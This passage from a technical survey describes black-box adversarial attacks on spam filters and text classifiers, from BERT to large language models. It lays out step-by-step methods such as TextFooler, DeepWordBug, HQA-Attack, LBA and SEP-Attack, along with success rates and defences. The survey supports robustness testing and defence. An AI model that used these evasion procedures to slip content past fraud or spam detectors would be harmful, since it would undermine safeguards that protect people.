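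This requires inputs to be spread fairly evenly through the space, and real ones may not be. An earlier theorem for untargeted attacks, which Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues restate, shows how strongly the guarantee depends on an even spread. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, the images of one class are spread perfectly evenly, and the classifier assigns that class less than half the space. Then at least 99.3% of those images are either already misclassified or within distance 1 of an image the classifier labels differently. For images of 10,000 pixels, a distance of 1 is a typical change of only 0.01 per pixel. But if the images are anywhere more than about 145 times as dense as an even spread, the theorem guarantees nothing at that distance.

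Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that real image classes occupy a rapidly shrinking share of the space of possible images as resolution rises, which undermines the theory. But in their experiments the gap between targeted and untargeted attacks was still small and narrowed as resolution rose, and they did not establish why. A payment with 30 fields is not high-dimensional in this sense, and words can't change by tiny amounts, so only direct experiments can show how large the gap is for fraud scorers and text classifiers.

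### A spam filter worked by hand

Consider a filter that adds up a weight for each word, adds a fixed bias of −2.0, and calls the message spam if the total is above 0. A message contains "free" (+2.0), "winner" (+1.5), "click" (+0.5) and "regards" (−0.5), and its other words have no weight. Its score is

2.0 + 1.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 − 2.0 = 1.5, so it is spam.

The spammer replaces "free" with "complimentary", which has a weight of +0.3:

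0.3 + 1.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 − 2.0 = −0.2, so it is legitimate.

The score had to fall by at least 1.5, and this swap lowered it by 1.7. Replacing "winner" with a word weighted +0.3 would have lowered it by only 1.2. The spammer could also keep the whole message and add three harmless words weighted −0.5 each, bringing the score to exactly 0.

If every change costs the same, the lowest-cost attack makes the most effective changes first. When costs differ, this rule can fail, even if effectiveness is measured per unit of cost. Suppose an attack must lower the score by 1.5. Change A lowers it by 1.7 and costs 3, B lowers it by 1.0 and costs 1, and C lowers it by 0.5 and costs 1. Choosing the largest reduction per unit of cost at each step gives B and then A, at a total cost of 4, although B and C together would be enough and cost 2. With many possible changes, this becomes the knapsack problem, which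 is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly.

### A game between spammer and filter

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, modeled the contest between a spammer and a spam filter's owner as a formal game. The spammer gains something from each spam that gets through and loses something with each change, so the spammer disguises a message only if the smallest loss needed to get it through is less than the gain. The filter's owner gains from correct labels and loses from wrong ones, and loses much more by blocking a legitimate message than by letting spam through. The spammer knows the filter completely, so this is not a black-box setting.

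The filter is a naive Bayes classifier, which adds up word weights much as in the example above. Each weight reflects how much more common the word is in spam than in legitimate mail. Finding the minimum-cost disguise is NP-hard, but Dalvi and colleagues round the weights to multiples of a fixed step, which allows an approximate solution in reasonable time. To counter these disguises, the filter identifies which other spam messages the spammer would have changed into each incoming message, and includes their probabilities when it classifies the message.

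One experiment compared an ordinary spam filter with one designed to anticipate the attack, using a public collection with 481 spam messages. With the smallest of three penalties for blocking legitimate mail, the ordinary filter missed 94 of them before any attack. When the spammer could add about 20 words to each message, the ordinary filter missed all 481 and the anticipating filter missed 93. When the spammer could only replace words with synonyms, the ordinary filter missed 408 and the anticipating filter missed 164. The anticipating filter did this well because it was given accurate information about the spammer's costs and strategy, which a real defender would have to guess.

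### Finding cheap evasions through queries

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, studied what a spammer can do without seeing inside the filter. Their attacker gets only labels, but knows which features the filter uses, can query any combination of them, and starts with one spam and one legitimate message. The cost of an attack is the total change from an ideal spam, weighted by feature. The attacker only needs to find an evasion that costs at most k times the minimum, which doesn't require learning the whole filter. The number of queries must be polynomial, meaning it grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

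For a linear filter with continuous features, their method works roughly as follows:

1. Change the spam's features one at a time to match the legitimate message. When the label flips, the last feature changed must have a weight other than zero.
2. Adjust that feature by repeated halving until the message is almost on the boundary, then step a fixed distance away.
3. From there, move each other feature until the label flips. The less a feature has to move, the greater its weight.
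4. Go back to the ideal spam and change only the feature with the most weight per unit of cost, until the filter passes the message.

Changing one feature is enough because the score and the cost are both sums over the features, so changing any other feature would move the score less for the same cost. The resulting cost is at most 1 + ε times the minimum, and the attacker can make ε as small as they like by sending more queries. The result may still be useless in practice. For example, the best feature to change might be a payment's amount, and the value that evades the filter might be negative.

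Words are harder because each one is either present or absent and can't be changed gradually. Lowd and Meek prove that even deciding whether a given word can ever affect the label is NP-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems whose solutions are easy to check. When every change counts equally, they can still find an evasion with at most twice the minimum number of changes. Their method starts from a legitimate message and treats it as a heavily changed version of the ideal spam. It keeps undoing single changes, or replacing two with one, as long as the filter still passes the result. It can't stop at a message with more than twice the minimum number of changes, because the most helpful change in the smallest evasion would then help more than the two least helpful changes in the current message combined, and could replace them.

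Lowd and Meek tested this on filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. More than half the evasions cost within 17% of the minimum, and the worst cost 50% more than the minimum. These figures exclude runs that never found a word whose change flipped the label (16% for one filter and 28% for the other). The median attack on the naive Bayes filter took 261,000 queries with a 23,000-word dictionary and 25,000 with the 1,000 most common words. At one query a minute, 261,000 queries take about six months, so a polynomial method can still be impractical. Lowd and Meek designed their method to be easy to analyse and expected domain knowledge to reduce the number of queries considerably.

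### Classifiers with one convex region

A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) extended the label-only results to any two-label classifier with at least one convex region. These include linear filters and anomaly detectors that accept everything inside a ball around typical behaviour.

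The problem is easier when the flagged region is convex and cost is a weighted sum of the changes to each feature. For D features, the inputs that cost at most C form a diamond with 2D corners, each of which changes only one feature. If the classifier flags every corner, it must flag the whole diamond because the flagged region is convex, so any evasion costs more than C. If it fails to flag a corner, the attacker has found an evasion that costs C. Repeating the test with larger or smaller diamonds narrows the range that contains the minimum cost. For a payment with 30 numerical fields, an attacker who at first knows the minimum only to within a factor of 1,000 can get within 10% of it in at most 420 queries.

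If the accepted region is the convex one, checking corners is not enough, because the diamond may touch that region along an edge or a face. Nelson and colleagues use a random-sampling method that takes on the order of D⁵ queries, or about 24 million for 30 fields.

When a linear model has several labels, each label's region is convex, and the two cases correspond to the two attack goals. An untargeted attack has to leave the true label's region, so the corner method applies. A targeted attack has to enter the target label's region, so it uses random sampling. The known guarantees are therefore much better for the untargeted goal, although a targeted method that needs fewer queries may exist.

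How an attacker measures cost can matter even more. Nelson and colleagues prove that when the flagged region is convex and cost is straight-line distance, every method needs exponentially many queries in the worst case. For 30 fields, their formula gives a minimum of about 44 billion queries to get within 10% of the lowest cost, but only about 3,700 to get within 50%. The theorem limits attackers who want a nearly optimal evasion, but many would accept a costlier one.

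### Searching through word substitutions

If a tester has 10 substitutes for each of the 20 words in a short complaint, each word has 11 options, counting the original. That makes 11²⁰ possible versions, or about 6.7 × 10²⁰. Trying them all at a million queries a second would take more than 21 million years.

Greedy search chooses substitutes one word at a time. For a 20-word text with 10 possible substitutes per word, it can first delete each word in turn to see which ones affect the score most, which takes 20 queries. It then tries the substitutes for each word in that order and keeps the best, for a total of at most about 220 queries. A more thorough version reconsiders all the remaining words after every change and needs up to 200 + 190 + … + 10 = 2,100 queries. Both versions require access to the classifier's scores.

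Lei, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification*, prove that finding the best set of changes is NP-hard in general, and show when the thorough version comes with a guarantee. Let f(S) be the highest score that the target label can reach when the attacker changes only words in the set S. The function is submodular if extra changes bring diminishing returns. That is, whenever T contains S and word i is outside T,

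f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ≥ f(T ∪ {i}) − f(T).

Greedy search then achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the largest increase possible with the same number of changes. This may not be enough to flip the label. If the target label's score starts at 10, has to reach 50, and could reach 60 with the best four changes, greedy search is guaranteed to reach only about 42 with four changes. The result applies to a targeted attack, but an untargeted attacker can run the search once for each wrong label and keep the best outcome.

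Diminishing returns fail when changing two words together raises the target's score by more than the sum of their separate effects. Replacing "let down" with "left disappointed" might raise the score by 0.30, while changing either word alone produces nonsense and raises it by 0.01. If two unrelated swaps raise it by 0.05 each, a greedy search limited to two changes picks those and misses the better pair.

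Lei and colleagues prove submodularity for two simplified kinds of network. The first is a convolutional network, which scores short windows of words. The windows must not overlap, the output weights must not be negative, and every permitted substitution must raise the response of every pattern detector. The second is a recurrent network, which processes one word at a time. Its memory must be a single number, and its weights and activation function must meet further conditions. The recurrent network in their experiments had 512 memory units, so the theorem doesn't cover it. Their attack, which also used the model's gradients, still cut that network's accuracy on real and fake news from 93.3% to 16.5%. Greedy search can evidently work well without a guarantee, but then only experiments can show how close it comes to the best attack.

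### What the theorems assume

All these results take the cost of each change, or the list of acceptable substitutes, as given, so a low-cost attack can still change what the message means. In Lowd and Meek's experiments, removing a product's name from a spam message cost the same as removing any other word, although it might ruin the advertisement. Their framework allows a higher cost for that word, but someone has to choose it, and the factor-of-2 guarantee requires equal costs.

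The query results also assume that the attacker knows the features and can submit any combination of them. A card thief may not know that the bank's scorer counts the card's payments over the past hour, and can't set that count directly. Nelson and colleagues point out that a real attacker has to submit actual objects, such as emails, and that finding an object that produces a given set of feature values is generally difficult.

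Finally, the query theorems assume that the classifier stays fixed while the attacker probes it. Dalvi and colleagues tried repeated rounds in which the filter and the spammer adapted to each other. The spammer added innocent-looking words, the filter learned to associate them with spam, and the spammer dropped them. After the next round of training, the words looked innocent again and the spammer went back to using them. The filter's performance kept alternating between two levels. Lowd and Meek left open whether knowing how to beat a filter today would still help after its next retraining.

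## Laboratory attacks on text classifiers

Most laboratory attacks on text use the same few public datasets, so results from different papers are roughly comparable. The four most common are MR (single sentences from film reviews, about 20 words long), IMDB (whole film reviews, about 215 words), Yelp (reviews of businesses, about 152 words) and AG's News (news items, about 43 words). Reviews are labelled positive or negative. AG's News has four labels: world, sports, business, and science and technology. The model attacked is usually BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018 and that developers fine-tune, or train further, on labelled examples of their own task.

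The results below are all for untargeted attacks, and mostly rely on software to judge whether the meaning has survived.

### Score access: TextFooler

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, introduced TextFooler, which later papers still use as a benchmark. It works as follows:

1. Delete each word in turn and submit what is left. The word's importance is F(text) − F(text without the word), where F is the score of the correct label. If the deletion changes the label, add the rise in the new label's score.
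2. Take the words in order of importance, skipping very common ones such as "the" and "when".
3. For each word, list up to 50 of its closest synonyms, using word vectors built for finding synonyms. Their cosine similarity to the original word must be at least 0.7.
4. Drop any synonym that is a different part of speech.
5. Put each remaining synonym into the text, and drop it if a sentence-similarity model scores the result below a set minimum.
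6. Submit the versions that are left. If any of them changes the label, choose the one most similar to the original and stop. Otherwise keep the synonym that lowers the correct label's score most, and go on to the next word.

One negative review described characters "cast in impossibly contrived situations" and "totally estranged from reality". TextFooler changed "contrived situations" to "engineered circumstances" and "totally" to "fully", and the model labelled the sentence positive.

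Jin and colleagues attacked 1,000 random texts from each dataset. The results for BERT were:

| Dataset | Accuracy before | Accuracy under attack | Words changed | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% | 166 |
| AG's News | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% | 357 |
| Yelp | 97.0% | 6.6% | 13.9% | 827 |
| IMDB | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| Fake news articles | 97.8% | 19.3% | 11.7% | 4,403 |

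These figures imply success rates between 80% and 93%. Two older kinds of neural network did worse than BERT, with accuracy below 4% on every dataset except fake news.

Most of the drop in accuracy came from choosing which words to replace. When Jin and colleagues replaced the same share of words but picked them at random, BERT's accuracy was 68.3% on MR and 80.8% on AG's News, compared with 11.5% and 12.5% under the full attack. The similarity filter weakened the attack only slightly. Removing it lowered accuracy on MR from 11.5% to 6.2%, and produced nonsense such as "very diction" in place of "very expressive".

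Jin and colleagues found it easy to get real news labelled as fake but much harder to get fake news labelled as real, which is the error a propagandist would want. The 19.3% in the table combines both kinds of error, so it probably makes the detector look weaker against propagandists than it was.

### Character edits: DeepWordBug

*Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2018) describes DeepWordBug, a program that also ranks words by their effect on the score, but then misspells them. It can turn "artist" into "artsit", "arxist", "artst" or "articst". A word-level model treats every word outside its fixed dictionary as the same "unknown" word, so a single typo can erase a word the model relied on.

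DeepWordBug makes typos in the highest-ranked words until it reaches a limit, which was 30 character edits in the main tests. It doesn't check after each edit whether the label has changed, which saves queries but often changes the text more than necessary. On the Enron collection of spam and legitimate emails, about 90% of the altered messages that fooled the model got the wrong label with more than 90% confidence, so rejecting uncertain classifications would have stopped few of them.

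*Blackbox Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences* (Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2018), the original workshop paper, reports the best-known result in its abstract, a fall in accuracy from 99% to around 40% on part of the Enron collection. In the longer paper, which used the whole collection, the accuracy of a word-level network fell from 96.4% to between 25.8% and 56.3%, depending on how the program ranked the words. The accuracy of a network that reads individual characters fell much less, from 95.6% to between 75.4% and 85.1%. The 40% figure is therefore about right for word-level models but too low for the character-level one.

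It is also a poor guide to how much spam would get through. Gao and colleagues found that 70% of the unknown words in the Enron data occur in spam, so typos make a message look more like spam. The attack was better at getting legitimate mail flagged than at getting spam past the filter. This bias probably also explains why random typos alone cut accuracy on Enron to 67.8%, when they lowered the same type of network's accuracy by less than 8 percentage points on each of the other seven datasets.

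A spelling corrector is an obvious defence. In a test with four labels, it raised accuracy from 12–15% to 62–82% when the attack changed one letter or swapped two neighbouring letters in each chosen word. When the attack deleted two letters per word, accuracy recovered only to 34%. BERT has some built-in protection because it splits unfamiliar words into familiar fragments instead of discarding them. Even so, *SEP-Attack* reports that DeepWordBug fooled BERT on 17–38% of texts within 100 queries.

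### Replacements suggested by a language model

Other attacks get their replacement words from a masked language model, which is trained to fill gaps in text. The attacker hides an important word, and the model predicts words that could fill the gap. Unlike synonyms from a list, these predictions depend on the context, so the model is unlikely to predict "shore" for "bank" in a sentence about loans.

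Attacks that replace a word by filling the gap it leaves can choose one that fits but changes the meaning. In "The service was terrible", "excellent" fits as well as "terrible" but reverses the true label. These attacks therefore depend heavily on a check that the new text is similar in meaning to the original. BAE, one such attack, was clearly less successful than TextFooler in Morris and colleagues' comparison, although the two attacks had different limits.

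### Label-only access: starting from a success

Label-only attacks on text follow the same approach as those on images. They change many words to flip the label, then undo as many of the changes as they can without flipping it back. Near the decision boundary, each answer from the classifier is informative because restoring one word may change the label.

Suppose the document router correctly labels this sentence as a complaint: "Your driver damaged the crates and refused to apologise." Random synonyms give "Your chauffeur harmed the boxes and declined to apologise", which the router labels "contract". The attacker then restores the words one at a time:

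| Word restored | Router's label | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| driver | Contract | Keep |
| crates | Contract | Keep |
| refused | Complaint | Undo |
| damaged | Contract | Keep |

The result is "Your driver damaged the crates and declined to apologise", with one word changed instead of four.

*HQA-Attack* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) refined this method. At each step, the program first tries the restoration that would bring the text closest in meaning to the original. It calculates similarity on the attacker's own computer, so only the label checks use queries. After each successful restoration, it recalculates the order because the best next step may have changed. With 20 changed words, restoring takes at most 210 queries.

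The program then looks for better synonyms for the words it could not restore. For each one, it tries five random synonyms and keeps the one closest in meaning among those that still fool the model. It uses that word's neighbours to estimate which direction in the space of word vectors improves the similarity, and picks a synonym in that direction. This avoids submitting all 50 synonyms.

An attack on a small neural network, with 1,000 queries per text, began from random starts that changed between 31% and 43% of the words. The final versions changed 8.8% of the words on AG's News and 3.3% on IMDB. Without the restoration step, those figures would have been 16.5% and 17.2%.

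These attacks are better compared by how few changes they need than by their success rates. Liu and colleagues gave every attack they compared the same random start, and that start determined whether the attack succeeded. BERT classified fewer than 3% of texts correctly afterwards, whichever attack followed. The attacks could change any number of words, so a text with a third of its words replaced still counted as a success.

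*TextHacker* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) counts an attack as successful only if it changes less than 25% of the words. The program estimates how important each word is. If changing a word in an already successful text brings back the correct label, the program raises its estimate for that position and becomes less likely to change it later. It also combines pairs of successful texts, taking each word from one or the other. Against BERT, it succeeded on 81.5% of IMDB reviews within 2,000 queries and changed 3.4% of the words on average.

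### LBA and small query budgets

Restoring words one by one has a drawback: once an attack has settled on a word, it may never reconsider it, even if a different combination would have needed fewer changes. Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *LBA*, addressed this with an attack that can return to any of the positions changed at the start. It begins with random synonyms and some restorations, then repeats three steps:

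1. Pick one of those positions at random and put in a random synonym.
2. Without querying the model, estimate how promising the new text is.
3. Submit it only if it passes a partly random test based on that estimate. If it fools the model, try restoring more of the original words.

The estimate is A × Q. A is higher for positions that were often changed in successful texts. Q measures quality, with half its weight on changing fewer words, a quarter on similarity of meaning, and the rest on grammar and fluency. The test compares the new text's estimate with the current one's and accounts for both texts' similarity to the original. A text that looks worse still has some chance of passing, which helps the search escape dead ends.

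Guo and colleagues attacked BERT on 500 texts from each dataset. They based the query budgets on how many queries TextFooler typically needs. LBA and the other label-only attacks shared the same random start, so they have one success rate:

| Dataset | Query budget | Success, label-only | Success, TextFooler | Words changed, HQA-Attack | Words changed, LBA | Words changed, TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
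| MR | 50 | 90.7% | 13.7% | 25.2% | 14.0% | 11.4% |
| MR | 150 | 94.6% | 73.2% | 14.4% | 12.1% | 14.9% |
| AG's News | 100 | 78.0% | 16.1% | 33.7% | 14.3% | 6.3% |
| AG's News | 300 | 87.7% | 55.9% | 14.9% | 12.7% | 14.4% |
| Yelp | 200 | 97.1% | 32.2% | 23.7% | 8.2% | 7.7% |
| Yelp | 600 | 99.6% | 80.1% | 12.9% | 6.6% | 8.3% |
| IMDB | 400 | 87.3% | 40.3% | 17.9% | 4.2% | 3.1% |
| IMDB | 1,000 | 93.3% | 75.0% | 10.1% | 3.7% | 5.4% |

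LBA's advantage over HQA-Attack is largest when few queries are allowed. With 200 queries on Yelp, LBA changed about a third as many words as HQA-Attack, but with 150 queries on MR, the two were close.

TextFooler looks weak at the smaller budgets partly because it ranks every word before changing any. On a 152-word Yelp review, the ranking alone uses about 152 of the 200 queries. Its few successes also come from the easiest texts, which makes its share of changed words look low. At the larger budgets, LBA succeeded more often and changed fewer words than TextFooler on all four datasets, although it didn't use the classifier's scores.

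### Whether hiding scores protects a model

An attacker who can see the scores can ignore them and run a label-only attack, so the best attack with scores is always at least as good as the best attack without them. LBA's results therefore show that TextFooler uses its queries poorly, not that scores are useless to an attacker. To measure how much hiding the scores protects a classifier, a tester has to compare the best score-based attack with the best label-only attack under the same limits.

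Yu and colleagues compared TextHacker with two score-based attacks that use evolutionary search, giving each attack 2,000 queries. TextHacker succeeded more often than both in 12 of 15 combinations of dataset and model. But evolutionary searches use many queries, and the two attacks performed worst when the query budget was small.

The experiments in *SEP-Attack* offer a harder comparison, because they include BBA, a score-based attack designed to save queries. These were the highest success rates of each kind against BERT within 100 queries:

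| Dataset | Best of four score-based attacks | Best of two label-only attacks |
|---|---|---|
| MR | 61.7% | 63.1% |
| AG's News | 40.5% | 33.0% |
| Yelp | 45.9% | 34.4% |
| IMDB | 45.4% | 27.8% |

Hiding the scores made no difference on short sentences but lowered the best success rate by about 18 percentage points on the longest texts. The LBA attack, which was not tested, might have narrowed the gap.

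So hiding scores seems to slow attacks without preventing them. With 1,000 queries, LBA fooled BERT on 93% of IMDB reviews while changing under 4% of the words. If nobody outside the company needs the router's scores, hiding them has no downside and makes a query limit more effective. But it doesn't replace the limit, and it does nothing against attackers who search on another model.

### Transfer: SEP-Attack

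Early results suggested that transfer attacks on text were weak. Jin and colleagues used TextFooler to alter IMDB reviews until they fooled one small network, then gave the altered reviews to BERT, which still labelled 90.2% of them correctly. One likely reason is that TextFooler stops as soon as the label flips, when the text has only just crossed the first model's decision boundary.

*SEP-Attack* uses several substitute classifiers and pushes text further past their decision boundaries. Its three-stage attack on BERT used four other classifiers for the same dataset: ALBERT and RoBERTa, which are closely related to BERT, and two older networks.

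First, it chooses four dissimilar sets of weights for the substitutes. One set might put most of the weight on RoBERTa, and another on the older networks. Different weights produce different altered texts, which improves the chance that one of them will fool the victim.

Second, it searches for altered texts under each set of weights. For each substitute model, it calculates a margin, which is the score of the correct label minus the highest score of any other label. It then replaces important words with the synonyms that most reduce the weighted sum of these margins, exceeding the 15% limit on changes and going to 20%. Finally, it restores the words that matter least until the text is back within the limit. Overshooting makes the search less dependent on getting the initial ranking right. Repeating this ten times for each set of weights produces about 40 candidates.

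Third, it selects the ten candidates most likely to transfer. It replaces a few of the changed words in each with close synonyms and checks that the text still fools the substitute models, because a text that works only with one exact wording is less likely to fool a different model. The attack succeeds if any of the ten fools the victim.

The success rates against BERT were:

| Dataset | SEP-Attack, 10 submissions | Best query-based attack, 100 queries | Best earlier transfer attack, 10 submissions |
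|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 70.2% | 63.1% | 38.0% |
| AG's News | 58.8% | 40.5% | 22.4% |
| Yelp | 93.0% | 45.9% | 42.7% |
| IMDB | 99.1% | 45.4% | 37.4% |

The gap on long reviews is large, but a budget of 100 queries particularly disadvantages query-based attacks there, because it is too small to test each word of an average review even once. With 1,000 queries, label-only attacks come close to SEP-Attack's success rate on IMDB. SEP-Attack's main advantage is that it needs few submissions, which makes it harder to stop with a query limit.

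The attack also assumes a well-prepared attacker, whose four substitute models had all learned the victim's labelling task from public data. A supplier trying to fool a company's document router would first have to collect and label similar documents, and the resulting substitutes might be less like the real model. An attacker with only one attempt would also do worse than one with ten.

The more elaborate parts of the method add little on AG's News. The full attack had a success rate of 58.8%, compared with 57.3% with random weights and 58.4% without the final selection. Most of the improvement over earlier transfer attacks therefore probably comes from the repeated search, with its overshooting and restoring, and a tester could leave out the other two parts.

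### Reducing the number of queries

Ranking words by deleting them one at a time takes one query per word, so a 200-word text takes 200 queries. The BinarySelect method instead deletes each half of the text in turn, keeps the half that affects the classifier's output more, and divides it again. It finds an influential word in about 16 queries, but it can miss important words by discarding the wrong half.

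Belde, Ramkumar and Rusert (2025) combined the two approaches in *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms*. One version deletes each sentence in turn to find the most influential one, narrows that sentence down if it is long, and then tests the remaining words individually. If the 200 words form ten sentences of equal length, this takes about 30 queries to find the first word.

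The saving over a whole attack is smaller, because the program still has to try synonyms and usually change several words. Against DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, successful attacks on IMDB took an average of 425 queries with word-by-word ranking, 484 with BinarySelect and 362 with the best sentence-based version. All three had success rates of 98% or 99%. The paper's main reported saving, about 26%, is relative to BinarySelect. The saving relative to word-by-word ranking was 15%, and the sentence-based attack changed 9% of the words instead of 7%.

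Against GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, a sentence-based version cut the average number of queries from 593 to 428 and raised the success rate from 90% to 98%. But against Meta's Llama 3, none of the sentence-based versions used fewer queries than word-by-word ranking. A tester with a tight budget could try the method on a small sample before relying on it.

Attackers can also save queries by learning which words most often change the label and trying those first on every text. Researchers at MIT studied cases where changing a single word reverses the label. They found that in some applications, about 0.1% of a 30,000-word vocabulary, or some 30 words, accounted for almost half of these reversals. Defenders can check whether their own model is too sensitive to these words.

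### Retraining on altered texts

The MIT researchers propose retraining the classifier on sentences altered this way, with their correct labels. Others have tried this defence against attacks that change several words, with mixed results.

Jin and colleagues added texts altered by TextFooler to BERT's training data, retrained the model from scratch, and repeated the attack. Accuracy under attack on MR rose only from 11.5% to 18.7%, although the attack had to change 21.0% of the words instead of 16.7%. Gao and colleagues reported a much larger gain against typos, from about 12% to 62%, but they don't describe running a fresh attack on the retrained model. A model can learn to handle one set of altered texts and still be vulnerable to new ones.

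Retraining can also help against attacks it wasn't designed for. *SEP-Attack* tested a version of BERT trained on texts altered by the gradient-based attack HotFlip. On AG's News, SEP-Attack's success rate was 33.3% against this version, compared with 58.8% against ordinary BERT. On IMDB, its success rate against the retrained version was still 85.4%. The benefit seems to depend heavily on the length of the text, probably because a long review gives the attacker many more words to choose from.

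### Large language models as classifiers

A large language model can classify a text if the prompt lists the labels and asks for one. The model may not have been trained on a given dataset, so it may rely less on words that happen to go with each label there. That could make it harder to fool by swapping synonyms.

Guo and colleagues found some support for this. With 200 queries per Yelp review, label-only attacks succeeded on 97.1% of texts against BERT, 74.7% against Vicuna and 63.1% against Llama 2, the latter two being open models from 2023. Success was lowest, at 50.7%, against a model they call GPT-4o, but the version they list is a text-to-speech model, so it is unclear what they tested. LBA also had to change between 9.8% and 22.3% of words to fool the larger models, compared with 8.2% for BERT.

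The advantage was much less consistent on MR's short sentences. With 50 queries, the attacks succeeded on 90.7% of texts against BERT, 89.6% against Llama 2, 96.6% against Vicuna and 71.7% against the supposed GPT-4o.

Transfer attacks were also less successful against larger models. The table combines the success rates in *SEP-Attack* with each model's ordinary accuracy to estimate its accuracy under attack:

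| Model | Yelp: before | Yelp: under attack | AG's News: before | AG's News: under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, fine-tuned | 97.1% | 7% | 93.0% | 38% |
| Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) | 94.2% | 33% | 81.6% | 50% |
| Mistral (7 billion parameters) | 93.6% | 25% | 75.0% | 44% |
| GPT-3.5 | 95.0% | 34% | 82.4% | 56% |

This doesn't necessarily mean that the larger models are more robust. Two of the substitutes were close relatives of BERT, so texts that fooled them were more likely to fool BERT too. An attacker who used language models as substitutes might do better against other language models.

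Belde and colleagues attacked Llama 3 directly, with access to its scores and no limit on the number of changed words. It was no more robust than DistilBERT, a small model, which suggests that size was a poor guide to robustness in these tests. Word-by-word ranking succeeded against Llama 3 on 98% of IMDB reviews, using 430 queries and changing 7% of the words on average. Against DistilBERT it succeeded on 99%, using 425 queries and changing 7% of the words. DeBERTa, another relative of BERT, was the hardest model to fool on IMDB, where the attack succeeded 70% of the time, but its success rate against DeBERTa on Yelp was 95%.

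The larger models often resisted better when the attacker had few queries or had to rely on substitute models, but a determined attacker with access to scores could still fool Llama 3 almost every time. The identifiable models in these tests date from 2024 or earlier and are far less capable than the best models of late 2026, which may be harder to fool.

Robustness also has to be weighed against ordinary accuracy. On AG's News, GPT-3.5 was about 11 percentage points less accurate than BERT on unaltered texts but about 18 points more accurate under attack. It would make fewer mistakes overall only if more than about 38% of incoming texts were attacks. On Yelp, where the two were almost equally accurate on unaltered texts, the threshold was about 7%. A fine-tuned small model could still be the better choice for a document router that receives few hostile documents, unless the errors attackers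 cause do much more harm than ordinary ones.

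## Experiments that compare targeted and untargeted attacks

On any one seed, a targeted attack can never take less effort than an untargeted one, but only experiments can show how much more it takes. Few researchers have tried both goals on the same seeds. Belinkov and Glass (2018), in *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing*, observed that most attacks on language models were untargeted, and suggested the reason was that a targeted attack typically requires the model's parameters. There were already exceptions, such as a targeted attack described in the survey *Towards a Robust Deep Neural Network in Texts* (2019), which could find the important words by blanking out each one in turn and checking the output. Untargeted attacks are still common in recent work, including that of Belde and colleagues and Liang and colleagues.

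### How the search changes with the goal

The attack library TextAttack has a separate function for each goal. The untargeted one lowers the correct label's score until another label scores higher. The targeted one raises the chosen label's score until it is the highest. *Efficient Combinatorial Optimization for Word-level Adversarial Textual Attack* (2021) describes these as the two usual objectives in research. If P(y) is the score of the correct label and P(t) the score of the target, an untargeted search maximises 1 − P(y) and a targeted search maximises P(t). With only two labels, these quantities are equal because the scores add up to 1. With more labels, the two searches can select different edits, as in the earlier complaint example. The targeted search came closer to changing the label there, but in other cases the untargeted search can come closer.

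Suppose the document router gives an invoice the scores in the first row below, and an attacker can make either of two edits:

| | Invoice | Credit note | Contract | Complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| After edit A | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| After edit B | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.05 |

An untargeted search selects edit A, which lowers the "invoice" score most, and it succeeds at once because "credit note" now has the highest score. A search for "contract" selects edit B, which raises that label's score from 0.10 to 0.35, but the router still returns "invoice", so the attacker needs another edit that moves slightly more than 0.05 of the score from "invoice" to "contract". A search for "credit note" would have selected edit A and succeeded just as quickly as the untargeted search.

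Two of TextAttack's settings can distort the results. The targeted goal uses label 0 as its target by default, so a tester who forgets to set a target measures attacks on whichever label comes first. The untargeted goal has an optional score limit. If the tester sets it, success depends on that limit instead of on a change of label. With a limit of 0.5, edit B would count as a success even though the router still returns "invoice".

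Yang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Semantic-Preserving Adversarial Text Attacks*, show how little of an existing attack has to change. Their program, BU-SPO, uses the model's scores to find the best replacement for each word or two-word phrase. It then builds a combination of up to 20 replacements, at each step trying every remaining one alongside the best combination so far. They made it targeted with three modifications:

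1. The attack succeeds only when the model returns the target label.
2. The program ranks replacements by how much they raise the target's score, instead of how much they lower the correct label's score.
3. When the program replaces the name of a person, place or organisation, it can use the most frequent name of the same kind in the target class. The untargeted version draws on names from outside the correct class.

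The third modification gives the targeted search a different set of permitted changes, so the two versions are not strictly comparable. It also requires texts sorted by class, and it can change the facts in a text. For example, it may turn a news story about one company into a story about another, a change that the router's test plan would rule out.

### How much harder a chosen label is

The clearest comparison comes from Liu, Lu and colleagues (2021) in *Effective and Imperceptible Adversarial Textual Attack via Multi-objectivization*. They tested their attack, HydraText, and five older ones on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs with three labels. The classifier decides whether the second sentence follows from the first ("entailment"), conflicts with it ("contradiction") or does neither ("neutral"). For example, if the first sentence is "A man is playing a guitar" and the second is "A man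 is making music", the correct label is "entailment".

The attacked models were BERT and two older networks, InferSent and ESIM. The attacks on each model started from every test pair of suitable length that the model labelled correctly, which gave between 2,122 and 2,433 pairs per model. An attack could make up to 6,000 queries, and it failed if it changed more than 25% of the words. Targeted attacks had to change the model's label from entailment to contradiction, or the reverse. For neutral pairs, the target was one of those two labels, chosen at random.

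HydraText keeps a collection of altered texts, with at most one for each number of changed words. It repeatedly picks one and tries three variations: replacing another word, restoring an original word, and swapping one replacement for another. It keeps the variations that bring the text closer to the goal or need fewer changes. To make the attack targeted, Liu and colleagues measured progress by the target label's score instead of the correct label's score.

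The results against BERT were:

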